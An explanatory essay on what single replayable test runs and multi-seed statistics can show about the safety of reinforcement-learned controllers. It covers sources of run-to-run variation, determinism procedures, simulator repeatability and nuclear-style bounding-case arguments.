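# Single fixed runs and multi-seed statistics as safety evidence for learned controllers

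## What is being claimed, and what varies between runs

A learned controller is a control rule whose parameters come from training rather than an engineer's calculation. Usually it is a neural network that reads sensor values many times a second and sends commands to motors, valves or thrusters. Many of these networks are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to increase the reward. Researchers have trained such controllers for robots, cars, aircraft, spacecraft and reactors.

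Before anyone installs a learned controller where it could hurt people, somebody has to produce evidence that it is safe enough. Test evidence comes in two main forms. A single fixed run uses inputs that are all specified in advance, so anyone can repeat it and get the same result. Multi-seed statistics summarise many runs that differ in their random numbers. Some approval regimes accept only the fixed run, some require the statistics, and several require both.

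Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a toy problem from a widely used reinforcement learning library, illustrates the difficulty. It simulates a small craft that has to land on a pad. At every step, the controller receives eight numbers (position, speed, tilt, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground) and fires the main engine, one of two side engines, or no engine. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100, with smaller adjustments for factors such as tilt and engine use. An attempt that scores at least 200 points counts as a solution. The craft starts each attempt at the top centre of the screen with a random push.

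Suppose a developer trains a network on this problem, stops training, fixes the simulator's random numbers, and runs the network for one flight, which lands with 240 points. What does this pass show?

A single fixed run that passes shows that one particular network lands after one particular push. Anyone with the same files can check this, which is useful, but the result is narrow. It does not show whether the network can handle a push to the other side, whether training again with the same settings would produce a network that lands at all, or even whether the same network would land after the same push on a different computer.

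### The terms

A *frozen controller* is a trained network whose parameters no longer change, and it is what somebody would install. The *training method* is the algorithm, data and settings that produced it. Running the method again with different random numbers produces a different controller. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between an "agent" and an "algorithm". It compares an agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with its settings filled in to a subspecies of rat. One safe controller does not show that its training method reliably produces safe controllers, and a method that usually does can still produce an unsafe one.

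A *rollout* is one complete test of a controller, in a simulator or on hardware. A *seed* is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator and so fixes every draw from it. A *training seed* fixes the randomness of training, such as the network's initial weights and the actions the controller tries, while an *evaluation seed* fixes the randomness of a test, such as pushes, wind and sensor noise. A *fixed run* is a rollout whose inputs, settings and seeds the tester writes down beforehand. A *replay* is a repeat of a fixed run that gives the same trajectory, exactly or within a stated tolerance.

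The *operating domain* is the range of conditions in which people intend to use the controller. The *acceptance criterion* is the limit, chosen before the test, that a result must meet; for the lander it is 200 points. The choice of criterion can by itself decide whether a controller passes. In *PyDSMC*, a paper on a software tool for testing trained networks, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues evaluated one network on a grid puzzle with moving obstacles. They estimated its probability of a collision at zero, but it reached its goal in only 49% of attempts because it often stood still until time ran out.

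*Licensing evidence* means the results that an approval formally depends on. A *supporting check* is an analysis that the applicant also reports but that the approval does not formally depend on.

### Four sources of variation

**Training seed.** Training with the same code and data but a different seed can produce a controller that behaves quite differently. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some seeds for a peg-insertion task produced a robot that turns the peg round by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. That works in simulation, but it needs precise timing and tends to fail on a real robot. Other seeds produced behaviour that transferred more reliably. Patterson and colleagues found worse behaviour on the lander, where some networks trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, "would simply fly off into oblivion" until the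 episode hit its time limit.

The **scenario and initial state** cover whatever the simulator or the tester sets before the controller acts, such as the push on the lander, the position of an object on a table, or the mass of a payload.

**Random disturbances within a rollout.** Noise can enter at every step through the sensors, the actuators or the physics. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) trained and tested controllers under several kinds of noise, with 256 rollouts per controller. They measured spread as the median distance between a rollout's score and the median score. For one common algorithm (TD3) on a simulated four-legged robot, the spread was 0.74 with random starting states and 143.77 with sensor noise. On a simulated two-dimensional runner, the figures were about 100 and 230. A tester who varied only the starting state would have seen almost no spread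 on the four-legged robot but a good deal on the runner, so it is hard to know in advance which of these two sources a test can leave out.

The distinction between scenario and disturbance is partly a matter of convention. The lander's optional wind changes throughout the flight, but it follows a fixed formula in time, and a single random draw before the flight sets the formula's starting offset and therefore the wind for the whole flight. A tester can classify this wind as part of the scenario or as a disturbance, as long as the test plan states which.

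**Runs can differ even when all seeds are equal.** Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding, and programs can carry state over from one run to the next. The version notes for Gymnasium's lander record a fix for the second problem. Earlier versions did not fully clear the simulated world between episodes, which made the behaviour non-deterministic. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes something in a robot's task halfway through, first replays each run without the change. It counts how many replays match the original bit for bit and how many keep the outcome of every instruction. The two counts can differ because a trajectory may drift in its last digits and still produce the same outcomes.

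Hardware adds variation that no seed controls. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested learned controllers on a cheap physical robot arm with ten fixed placements of the objects. In each of twelve pairs of tests, the same frozen controller ran twice on the same ten placements. The two scores in a pair differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10.

### A hundred repeats, one observation

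If the developer replays the lander's successful run a hundred times in a fully deterministic simulator, all hundred replays will pass. Together they count as only one successful test, because each replay repeats the same run exactly.

Let *p* be the share of landings in the operating domain that the controller would fail. If the developer had drawn a hundred independent landings from that domain, the probability of a hundred passes would be (1 − *p*)^100, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3%. A hundred passes would then rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

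When the runs are replays, all 100 have the same result. If the developer picked the starting push at random, the probability of a hundred passes is therefore the probability of one pass, 1 − *p*, which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds 95%. So a hundred passes rule out only a controller that fails more than 95 landings in 100, just as a single pass would. If the developer picked the push by hand, the passes do not rule out even such a controller.

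If every pair of *n* results has correlation *r*, their average is as precise as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. This equals *n* when *r* = 0 and 1 when *r* = 1, however large *n* is, and intermediate correlations give values in between. The case *r* = 1 is the deterministic one, in which nothing uncertain affects the score and, as Flageat and colleagues note, every rollout of a controller returns exactly the same value.

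A hundred replays with identical trajectories provide no more information about landing than one does, but they are decent evidence that the fourth source of variation is under control on that machine. A fixed run needs that control if other people are to check it.

On a physical robot, by contrast, a repeat is almost a fresh test, though still of the same ten placements. In Cowling's repeat tests, 40 of the 120 placements changed outcome, compared with about 44 expected from fully independent draws at the same success rates. Simulated episodes can also be less independent than they look. Before its latest version, the lander's software did not draw a new wind offset between episodes, so consecutive landings flew through parts of the same wind.

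### Two meanings of "multi-seed"

A paper's results "over 20 seeds" may come from 20 trained controllers or from 20 tests of one controller. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, uses 20 seeds to train each method 20 separate times on each of eight tasks.

In *Adaptive PID Control for Robotic Systems via Hierarchical Meta-Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Yu (2025) trained networks to tune PID control, the standard feedback formula of industrial robots. Their abstract mentions a multi-seed analysis across "100 random initializations", by which they mean tests. According to the appendix, the training seed stayed at 42 throughout, and the hundred seeds varied the starting trajectory, the disturbances, the noise and the controller's own exploration, over 10,000 episodes in all. This is a respectable sample of tests, but a reader from machine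 learning will take the abstract's phrase to mean a hundred networks that started from different weights.

Much of the dispute over fixed runs and seed statistics comes from this ambiguity. One party objects that the applicant used only one seed, meaning one training run, and the applicant answers that there were a hundred, meaning a hundred test flights. Both are correct, but they are counting different things, so the disagreement remains.

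A paper can explain what varied between runs in a sentence. *dFlowGRPO* (2026), which studies an image-and-text model rather than a controller, reports results for its trained models under two additional evaluation seeds and states that repeating the training was too expensive. Readers can therefore tell that the evaluation seed varied while the trained models stayed the same.

It is harder to recover from a design that ties both kinds of randomness to one number. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) each seed controls the network's initial weights, the sampling during training and the randomness of the test environment together. Patterson and colleagues likewise vary both at once in a 50-run example. That is fine when the question is how the algorithm does overall. But the total variance of the scores is a sum:

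total variance = variance between the controllers' average scores + average variance within each controller's scores

With one test per training, a tester can't separate the variation caused by training from the variation caused by testing. Separating them requires running each frozen controller several times, which Cowling did for some controllers. Two controllers trained with the same method on the same 100 demonstrations differed widely, with one scoring 6 out of 10 and the other 0. The second scored 0 again when he re-tested it, which is hard to explain by chance variation between tests.

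Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures for the spread across training runs and the spread across rollouts of a fixed policy (their term for a frozen controller). They also warned that randomness from training can affect the rollout measure unless the tester holds it constant.

### Three claims

What a test has to vary depends on what its author wants to assert. For a learned controller there are three assertions worth keeping apart, and short names help:

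- The *scenario claim*: this frozen controller meets the limit in a named scenario.
- The *rate claim*: this frozen controller fails rarely across its operating domain.
- The *method claim*: this training method reliably yields safe controllers.

| | Training seed | Scenario and initial state | Disturbances within a rollout | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenario claim** | Hold fixed: the controller already exists | Hold fixed, by name | Hold fixed if the scenario spells them out; sample if the claim covers, say, any gust | Hold fixed if the test computes as the installed system will; otherwise sample |
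| **Rate claim** | Hold fixed | Sample from the operating domain | Sample | As for the scenario claim |
| **Method claim** | Sample: one training per seed | As required by whichever claim defines "safe" | As required by whichever claim defines "safe" | Hold fixed for one training set-up; sample if others will train elsewhere |

The claim that a method yields safe controllers means nothing until someone defines what makes a single controller safe, which will be either staying within a limit in a named scenario or having a low failure rate. If the test of each controller is sloppy, training twenty of them gives a precise estimate of a poorly defined quantity.

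None of the three claims follows from another without an extra argument. A pass in one scenario is weak evidence of the failure rate, unless the scenario is a *bounding case*, one at least as severe as every other in its class. A lander that fails only once in ten thousand flights may still fail in the scenario the regulator named. If 95 of 100 training runs produce good landers, the installed lander may be one of the other five, and flying it is a more direct way to find out than training more. One good lander is only a single sample from its training method, so it is weak evidence of how often the method produces good landers.

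When an authority approves one frozen controller that nobody will retrain, the claim about the training method is almost irrelevant. It starts to matter when the operator plans to retrain the controller in service and wants the approval to carry over. EASA, the European aviation regulator, is interested in both the algorithm and the model. *The research objectives and expected outcome*, the page for one of its machine learning projects, lists "ML algorithm and model robustness/stability" among the things to verify. Grouping the two is harmless as long as nobody presents evidence about the algorithm as evidence about the model.

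Fixed seeds are clearly the right choice for comparing two controllers. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tests each controller every 100 training episodes on the same 50 evaluation seeds, so that a rise in the score reflects a change in the controller and not easier starting conditions. The average over those seeds can't be taken as an estimate of a failure rate in the wider domain without an argument that the 50 starting conditions represent that domain.

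### What researchers usually report

Common practice in reinforcement learning supports these claims less well than the volume of published results suggests. In their paper for the 2025 QEST+FORMATS conference, Gros and colleagues describe three usual ways of reporting a trained network. Some papers, including those that introduced the well-known algorithms DQN and PPO, show the training curve of a single seed. Others average the curve over several trainings and add a standard deviation or a confidence interval, and a third group gives the average with the lowest and highest values. Gros and colleagues name examples but don't count papers, so their account can't show how common each practice is.

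All three rely on the training curve, which plots the reward a network collects while it is still learning. During that time the network keeps changing and tries actions it would not take in service. Gros and colleagues therefore froze the learning after every training step on a few standard problems and ran separate evaluation rollouts. Most of the time, the training curve lay outside the confidence interval of the measured performance. The two also peaked at different times, so a developer who picked the network at the peak of its training curve would have installed one that performed well below the best available. The curve and the measurement agreed on some problems, but Gros and colleagues say such cases were rare and they had to look for them.

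A single training curve is one sample for the table's method claim. An average over seeds is better evidence for that claim, but it averages reward and seldom compliance with a safety limit. Neither supports a rate claim, because neither comes from testing a frozen controller. Gros and colleagues also point out that papers mostly report the average over training runs, while in practice a developer installs the controller from the best one.

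## How a run is made repeatable, and where this fails

If the lander's developer sends an outside assessor only the network and the seed, the assessor may not reproduce the 240-point flight, because the result also depends on the software, the hardware and sometimes what else the computer is doing at the time.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the weights. The developer stops training, saves the network's parameters to a file and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Some training software also keeps running averages for rescaling the sensor readings, and those have to stop updating too.

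2. Take the most probable action. Many networks output a probability for each action and draw one at random, which helps them explore during training. For a replay the controller takes the action with the highest probability instead. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that in a deterministic Atari simulator 100 repeats of such a controller give 100 identical trajectories. If the installed controller is going to draw its actions at random, though, the version that always takes the top action is a different controller, and the developer should keep the random draws and seed them.

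3. Seed every generator. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source of randomness its own seeded generator, so an extra draw in one place does not shift the draws everywhere else. The generators people miss tend to sit inside libraries. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, tested programs that design RNA molecules and found that runs with the same seed disagreed. One reason was a second generator inside the folding library, which their seed did not reach and which moved on with every call.

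4. Pin the software and hardware. Nagarajan and colleagues ran one deterministic training program on two machines. Each machine reproduced its own learning curve exactly, but the two curves differed. The machines had different graphics processors (GPUs), operating systems and library versions, so the comparison can't identify the cause, and a developer has to record all three.

5. Fix the time step and the thread order. Many driving simulators run on game engines, which often use the duration of the last frame as the next physics step. A busy computer then simulates slightly different physics. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, recommend a fixed step. They also describe a debugging tool that forces all processes onto one processor core, so that threads cannot overtake one another.

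6. Log the inputs. The log should hold every sensor value, command and time stamp that reaches the controller. With it, an assessor can feed the recorded sensor values to the network without the simulator and check that the same commands come out, which shows whether a mismatch comes from the controller or from the simulator. In Jankowski (2026), *NetForge RL*, a simulator for training network-defence software, time stamps count from a seeded starting date and never come from the computer's clock.

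7. Replay the run and compare hashes of the trajectory. Jankowski stores the fingerprint of a reference trajectory and also hashes everything the simulator outputs. An automatic test repeats the comparison when the code changes, and checks that two simulators taking turns in one process do not disturb each other.

*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, documents the equivalent settings for a library that trains language models by reinforcement learning. These settings typically reduce throughput by 10–30%, and by more if a separate reward model must also be deterministic. Some GPU operations have no deterministic version, and for these the software prints a warning and continues. The lander's network is small enough to run on a single processor core, which avoids most of these problems, but a controller that processes camera images may be too large for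 that.

### Bit-for-bit and within a tolerance

A hash comparison shows only whether two runs match exactly, since a difference in the last bit of one number changes the hash. Any mismatch means that something is still uncontrolled, so bit-for-bit replay is a very good way to detect incomplete control. It is less good as a condition of acceptance, because drift in the last digits often leaves the outcome unchanged.

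The alternative is to accept a replay that stays close enough to the original run, which requires the stored trajectory, a measure of distance and a limit. For cars and pedestrians at a junction, Chance and colleagues rejected a limit of 1 metre because it cannot distinguish a collision from a near miss, and a limit of 10^−12 metres because harmless rounding would exceed it. They chose 1 centimetre, and advise setting the limit for each case, taking the vehicles' speed into account.

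The distance measure matters as much as the limit. Chance and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each road user's position at each moment across all repeats, and reported the largest value. In a pilot experiment, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost perfectly and three were out by roughly 10 centimetres or more. If those three were out by exactly 10 centimetres, the standard deviation would be only about 0.55 centimetres, which is within the tolerance, but an assessor who replayed one of them would get a run that was 10 centimetres off. For replay, the limit should therefore apply to the largest difference between any single run and the reference.

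The pilot also shows why a few matching replays are weak evidence that a set-up is repeatable. If 3 runs in 1,000 deviate, there is still about a 74% chance (0.997^100) that 100 repeats will all agree. Chance and colleagues therefore used 1,000 repeats per test.

### Why equal seeds can give different results

**Rounding depends on order.** Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. A computer that keeps three digits can therefore get two answers for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the same happens with the second 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but behave the same way. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

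Chance and colleagues point out that rounding error is the same every time if the program, hardware, settings and order of operations are the same. People often blame rounding itself when runs differ, but this is a mistake, because something has to change the order of operations first.

**Parallel processors change the order of addition.** Each output of a neural network is a sum of many products. A GPU divides the sum among many threads, and some of its routines add the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish. A model's output can also depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch, and Hu and colleagues need a special setting to prevent this.

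**Asynchronous simulators make results depend on timing.** In many robot systems, the simulator, camera software and controller run as separate programs that exchange messages. If the simulator does not wait for the controller, a command that arrives a few milliseconds late can take effect one step later. Seeds do not control this timing. Hu and colleagues encounter the same problem when a language model calls outside tools during training. Tool run times and the order of requests vary between runs, and the documentation states that full determinism does not work in this setting.

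**When a run stops at a time limit, its result depends on the computer's speed.** The programs that Chen and colleagues tested search for an RNA sequence that folds into a target shape, and originally stopped when a time limit ran out. Runs of the same program with the same nominal seed solved different numbers of targets. Over six runs per seed, the within-seed standard deviation was 2.04 targets out of 60. The improvement they wanted to measure was 2.87 targets, so comparing two single counts would have been nearly meaningless. Their result holds because they compared the methods in pairs within each run. The workload explains part of the variation. One configuration made 87.3 calls per target to its main folding predictor when it shared a worker with more jobs, and 130.7 when it shared with fewer.

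Chen and colleagues replaced the time limits with a fixed number of iterations and a maximum of 150 calls to the predictor, and seeded the hidden generator before each attempt. They ran the programs while 96 other processes competed for the machine. With these limits, both programs gave bit-identical results on all four test targets, whereas with the old settings one program did so on one target and the other on none.

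A controller that plans until a deadline considers fewer plans on a slow or busy computer, so it may choose a worse one. Replacing the deadline with a fixed number of iterations makes the test repeatable, but the installed controller still has to act in time. The test therefore represents the installed system only if its computer can always finish that many iterations before the deadline.

### How a feedback loop enlarges a rounding difference

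A difference in the sixteenth digit sounds harmless, and in a single calculation it usually is. A controller, however, acts on a state that its own earlier actions produced. Let δ₀ be the first small difference between two replays, and suppose that controller and craft together multiply any small difference by a factor λ at every step. After *t* steps the difference is about

δₜ ≈ δ₀ · λᵗ

With λ = 1.05, a difference of 10^−16 metres grows to 1 centimetre in about 660 steps, or 33 seconds at 20 steps a second. Neural networks commonly calculate in single precision, where rounding errors are nearer 10^−7, and a difference of 10^−7 metres grows to 1 centimetre in about 236 steps, or 12 seconds. If λ is 0.95, the difference shrinks towards zero. A controller that keeps steering the craft back to a set path tends to have this effect, so good control often makes it easier to replay a run within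 a tolerance.

The gap between two replays can also grow suddenly when the controller chooses among discrete actions. The lander's network scores four actions, and the one with the highest score is taken. When the top two scores are almost equal, a rounding difference can reverse their order, so that one replay fires the main engine and the other does not. The trajectories then differ by the effect of one burst of thrust.

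Nagarajan and colleagues measured this kind of growth during training, where the feedback loop also includes the network's own learning. They trained groups of five networks for 20 million steps on the Atari game *Breakout*. In one group, the networks had identical seeds and deterministic GPU operations, and all five had identical learning curves and finished on 146.7 points. In another, the networks had the same seeds but ordinary GPU operations, so only the rounding could differ. They finished on an average of 126.5 points with a standard deviation of 15.7, or 12.4% of the average. The rounding took tens of thousands of steps to change the networks' choices of action, after which the networks saw different games and learned different things. Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread, but there is little doubt that rounding caused it, because the deterministic group had no spread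 at all.

The experiment dates from 2018 and the libraries have changed since, but in June 2026 Hu and colleagues still warned that some GPU operations had no deterministic version. Because the training seed and the code may not be enough to recreate the controller, the assessor needs the file of weights for approval.

### How repeatable are driving simulators?

Chance and colleagues tested CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a commercial game engine. They ran six scenarios 1,000 times each, with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. Each scenario put two vehicles, two pedestrians or a mixture on fixed routes at a T-junction. The vehicles followed closely spaced waypoints under ordinary PID control, with no learned controller. Other programs loaded the processors to various levels up to 95%. The table gives the largest standard deviation of any road user's position.

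| Scenario | All results | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | below a billionth of a cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | below a billionth of a cm | below a billionth of a cm |

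The simulator met the 1-centimetre tolerance only when the computer was not too busy, and only up to the moment of impact. One scenario met it by just 0.2 millimetres, and two of the six would have failed at a tolerance of half a centimetre. In an earlier trial, the game engine's settings for greater determinism made no significant difference.

Chance and colleagues advise stopping a test at the collision. That is sensible if the acceptance criterion is "no collision", but a criterion about how hard the car hits something else afterwards depends on the part of the run after the collision, which is not repeatable.

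These results come from one computer and an old version of CARLA, but later work suggests that the problem persists. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reviews studies of driver-assistance software in which the same scenario gave inconsistent results, both within one simulator and between simulators. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), which is mainly about web services, reports that a recent empirical study found a third of driving scenarios in CARLA potentially flaky, meaning that the same code could pass on one run and fail on another. The causes identified included software bugs and the rendering engine.

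The controller can also make runs differ. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a lift system whose simulator is deterministic but whose dispatcher assigns lifts by a randomised search. Its other example, a small wheeled robot, has almost every source of variation: the physics engine, rounding, event scheduling, image processing, message delays, and a neural network whose computing time varies.

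According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, some testers discard flaky tests, some train a classifier to predict flakiness from a few runs, and some run each scenario in two simulators and put more trust in results that agree. Discarding flaky tests is risky for safety evidence because a scenario that flips between pass and fail under tiny differences is probably close to the controller's limit, and assessors most need to see those scenarios. Agreement between two simulators makes a result more credible, but it does not make either run repeatable.

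### What a successful replay proves

If the hashes match, the assessor has good reason to believe that the reported result came from these weights, this simulator and these inputs. The assessor can stop the flight at any step, inspect the sensor readings and the network's commands, then change one input and see what follows. Nagarajan and colleagues value exact repetition because it lets other people investigate a suspicious result, even if the result turns out to be false.

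A result that repeats exactly may not be typical. Anyone who repeated the deterministic *Breakout* training on the same set-up would get 146.7 points, but five networks that differed only in their initial weights averaged 108.6, with a standard deviation of 47.4. Testing from a single starting state can mislead in the same way. The deterministic network's score from one such state swung sharply between consecutive checkpoints, though each score was exactly repeatable.

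A matching replay does not mean the controller is safe. A fixed list of engine commands, worked out in advance for one particular push, would land the craft on every replay without reading any sensors. Nagarajan and colleagues cite studies in which simple programs did well at deterministic Atari games by memorising sequences of actions. A simulator can also give the same wrong result every time. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, meaning that repeats agree with each other, from accuracy, meaning that they agree with the real world.

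Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, go further and deny that same-seed repetition counts as reproducibility at all. Running the same code with the same seed is, in their term, "identity". Reproducibility starts when the tester changes the threads, the library versions or the order of additions, or moves to another device, and the result survives. They call it an invalid claim to report only that a result is reproducible given the same seed. Their proposed score is

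rep = 1 − (variance under such changes / allowable variance)

and a system passes if the score is at least zero. The two colliding vehicles in CARLA, before impact and at moderate load, would score 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04 against a 1-centimetre tolerance, a bare pass.

The paper is theoretical and reports that nobody has yet verified its claims on a real system, so this argument rests on logic alone. The paper is right about the word, because repeating the same computation cannot show that a result would hold under a different one. But "invalid" is too harsh if the developer claims only that others can trace the result. Getting identical runs is also not automatic, as the CARLA experiments show.

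Perturbed repeats are worth adding to any fixed run because they take little effort and can show whether rounding-level differences change the outcome. If the lander still scores close to 240 when the assessor changes the processor and the thread count, those differences do not matter in that scenario. If it sometimes crashes, the fixed run was close to the boundary between landing and crashing, which the hash could not have shown.

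## How one fixed run can carry a safety claim

A replayed and hash-matched landing still covers only one push, and an approval has to cover all the others. Nuclear engineers have long bridged that gap with an argument in place of more runs. It has four premises:

1. The bounding premise: the scenario is at least as severe as every other scenario in its class.
2. The model premise: where the simulator is wrong, it errs on the pessimistic side.
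3. The result premise: the simulated outcome meets the acceptance criterion.
4. The identity premise: the controller in the run is the one that somebody installs.

Suppose the outcome that matters is a peak temperature. Let J(s) be the real peak in scenario s, Ĵ(s) the simulated peak, s* the bounding case and L the limit. Then for every scenario s in the class,

J(s) ≤ J(s*) ≤ Ĵ(s*) ≤ L

The three inequalities are the first three premises, in order. The identity premise ensures that J describes the installed machine, not an earlier version.

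The run supplies only the last inequality. The bounding premise extends the result to untested scenarios, as random sampling does in a statistical test. A tester who picks landings at random can infer something about the rest because chance made the selection. A bounding argument relies instead on a reason to think the untested scenarios are milder than the tested one. If that reason is wrong, replaying the run will not reveal the error, however many times it is repeated.

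Braking shows how strong such a reason can be. A car at speed v with steady deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the distance grows with speed and shrinks with deceleration. If speeds range from 10 to 20 metres per second and decelerations from 5 to 8 metres per second squared, the worst case is a car at 20 metres per second that decelerates at 5, which needs 40 metres. This one calculation covers every combination in those ranges without using probabilities. It works because the outcome is *monotone*, meaning that it moves in only one direction as each input increases, so the worst case is at a corner of the range.

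Analysts usually look for the worst case in the simulator, since they can't cause hundreds of real accidents. They then know that Ĵ(s) ≤ Ĵ(s*), but only for the simulator. They can extend this conclusion to the real plant only if the simulator is pessimistic in every scenario of the class, not just the chosen one, because a scenario that looks mild in the simulator might be severe in reality.

### Choosing the case

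The main international guide to this method is *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-2), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2019. "Deterministic" here means that the analyst assumes an accident has happened and calculates what the plant does, without considering at that stage how likely the accident is.

The analyst first lists the events that could start an accident, using hazard studies, operating experience and the lists for similar plants. The analyst then groups events that threaten the plant in a similar way and need similar systems to stop them. In an IAEA example, the group "loss of main feedwater" includes one feedwater pump stopping, all of them stopping, and a break in the feedwater line that operators can isolate. Finally, the analyst selects bounding scenarios from each category of events, and may combine several events or exaggerate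 their consequences so that one scenario covers the whole group.

A single scenario is rarely enough, because how severe a scenario is depends on the acceptance criterion. When a coolant pipe breaks, the fuel must stay cool and the containment building must withstand the pressure. The IAEA warns that inputs that are pessimistic for one criterion may not be pessimistic for the other. For example, high containment pressure helps water refill the core, so the US rules for emergency cooling require an analyst checking the fuel to assume low pressure, with every pressure-reducing system working. An analyst checking the building would assume high pressure.

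Nuclear practice uses one fixed run for each criterion and class of accident, and each run is chosen after a search. The licensing case may be a single calculation, but the evidence that it is the right one comes from many calculations.

### Conservative assumptions and the single failure

The United States wrote many of these assumptions into law. *Appendix K to Part 50* of the US federal regulations covers calculations of what happens when a reactor loses coolant through a broken pipe. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reactor shuts down, so emergency systems have to pump in water before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, gets too hot. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

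| Part of the calculation | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|
| Power before the break | At least 1.02 times the licensed power, unless the applicant justifies a smaller allowance for instrument error |
| Decay heat from fission products | 1.2 times the values in a proposed standard of 1971 |
| Break | A spectrum of sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the primary coolant system |
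| Coolant pumps while the core refills | Locked if that gives the hottest cladding, otherwise running free |
| Emergency cooling equipment | Whatever is left after the most damaging single failure |

The first two assumptions multiply. A reactor at 1.02 times its licensed power, with decay heat at 1.2 times the standard values, has 1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224 times the decay heat that the standard gives for licensed power. This 22% margin applies before the analyst considers the pipe.

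The last row is the *single-failure assumption*. The analyst assumes that one more component fails, besides the broken pipe and everything the break damages, and must choose the most harmful failure without estimating its probability. For the lander, the equivalent would be losing the engine whose loss would do the most harm. The assumption requires a fixed amount of redundancy but doesn't cover two independent failures at once. The IAEA puts multiple failures in a separate category of more extreme accidents, for which it allows less pessimistic analysis.

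Appendix K requires the analyst to search for the worst case rather than assume it lies at the end of a range. For example, the discharge coefficient, which sets how fast coolant escapes through the break, is uncertain. The analyst must try at least three values between 0.6 and 1.0. If the results suggest that the cladding gets hottest at a value below 0.6, the analyst must extend the range until it includes the maximum. So few values suffice only if the temperature changes smoothly between them, and there is good physical reason to expect that for water escaping through a hole.

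Pessimistic assumptions can make a safety analysis less cautious. According to the IAEA, two such assumptions can cancel out, and one that is pessimistic at the start of an accident may become optimistic later. Pessimistic inputs can also hide the real sequence of events by producing one that would never happen. For these reasons, analysts now rarely use the fully conservative method, in which both the physics and the inputs are unfavourable. They usually combine realistic physics with unfavourable inputs and equipment failures, and vary the inputs to justify their choice.

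The NRC has moved in the same direction. After considerable research into this kind of accident, it amended its rules (NRC, 1988), which now also allow a realistic model if the applicant accounts for the model's uncertainty (eCFR). Analysts often do this by sampling. *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (NRC, 2000) let plants reduce the 2% allowance on power. Regulators had used large margins to compensate for what they didn't know, and they relaxed those margins as knowledge improved. The IAEA still accepts the fully conservative method where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. Learned controllers seem to fit that description, but the method also requires the analyst to know which direction is unfavourable.

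### How much a controller counts in the analysis

In conservative accident analysis, the IAEA recommends giving a plant's ordinary control systems no credit for making an accident less severe. The analysis assumes they operate only if that would make the accident worse, and separate safety systems have to bring the reactor to a safe state.

When a learned controller is part of the ordinary control system, most of the accident analysis does not depend on how good the network is. The analyst can ignore the network's weights and assume the most harmful commands that its actuators could carry out, because if the safety systems cope with those, they cope with whatever the network does. The existing lists of events already include some of these cases, such as control malfunctions that increase the steam flow and the uncontrolled withdrawal of a bank of control rods, which raises the reactor's power.

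A sceptical assessor would worry more about combinations of faults. Conventional faults tend to affect one system at a time, but a network that controls rods, pumps and valves together could send wrong commands to all of them at once. An analyst would need to check that the bounding scenarios include such combinations.

The controller does count in a second kind of analysis, which covers disturbances that operators expect during a plant's lifetime, such as a pump that stops. The aim is to show that the control systems can handle the disturbance without triggering the safety systems. The IAEA recommends realistic assumptions and notes that analysts normally leave out uncertainties. A run of this kind would show what the learned controller does, but it lacks the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that support the claim in the accident analysis. It supports a claim about the disturbance in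 that run, and the analyst needs some other reason to extend the claim to similar disturbances.

### Predictable and repeatable electronics

Reactor engineers also use "deterministic" in a second sense. Regulators expect the electronics that control and protect a reactor to be predictable and repeatable, meaning that the same inputs give the same outputs within a known time. If an accident analysis assumes that a pump starts within ten seconds, electronics that occasionally take twenty seconds to start it would undermine the analysis. This expectation applies to the equipment, regardless of how the analyst chose the accident scenario.

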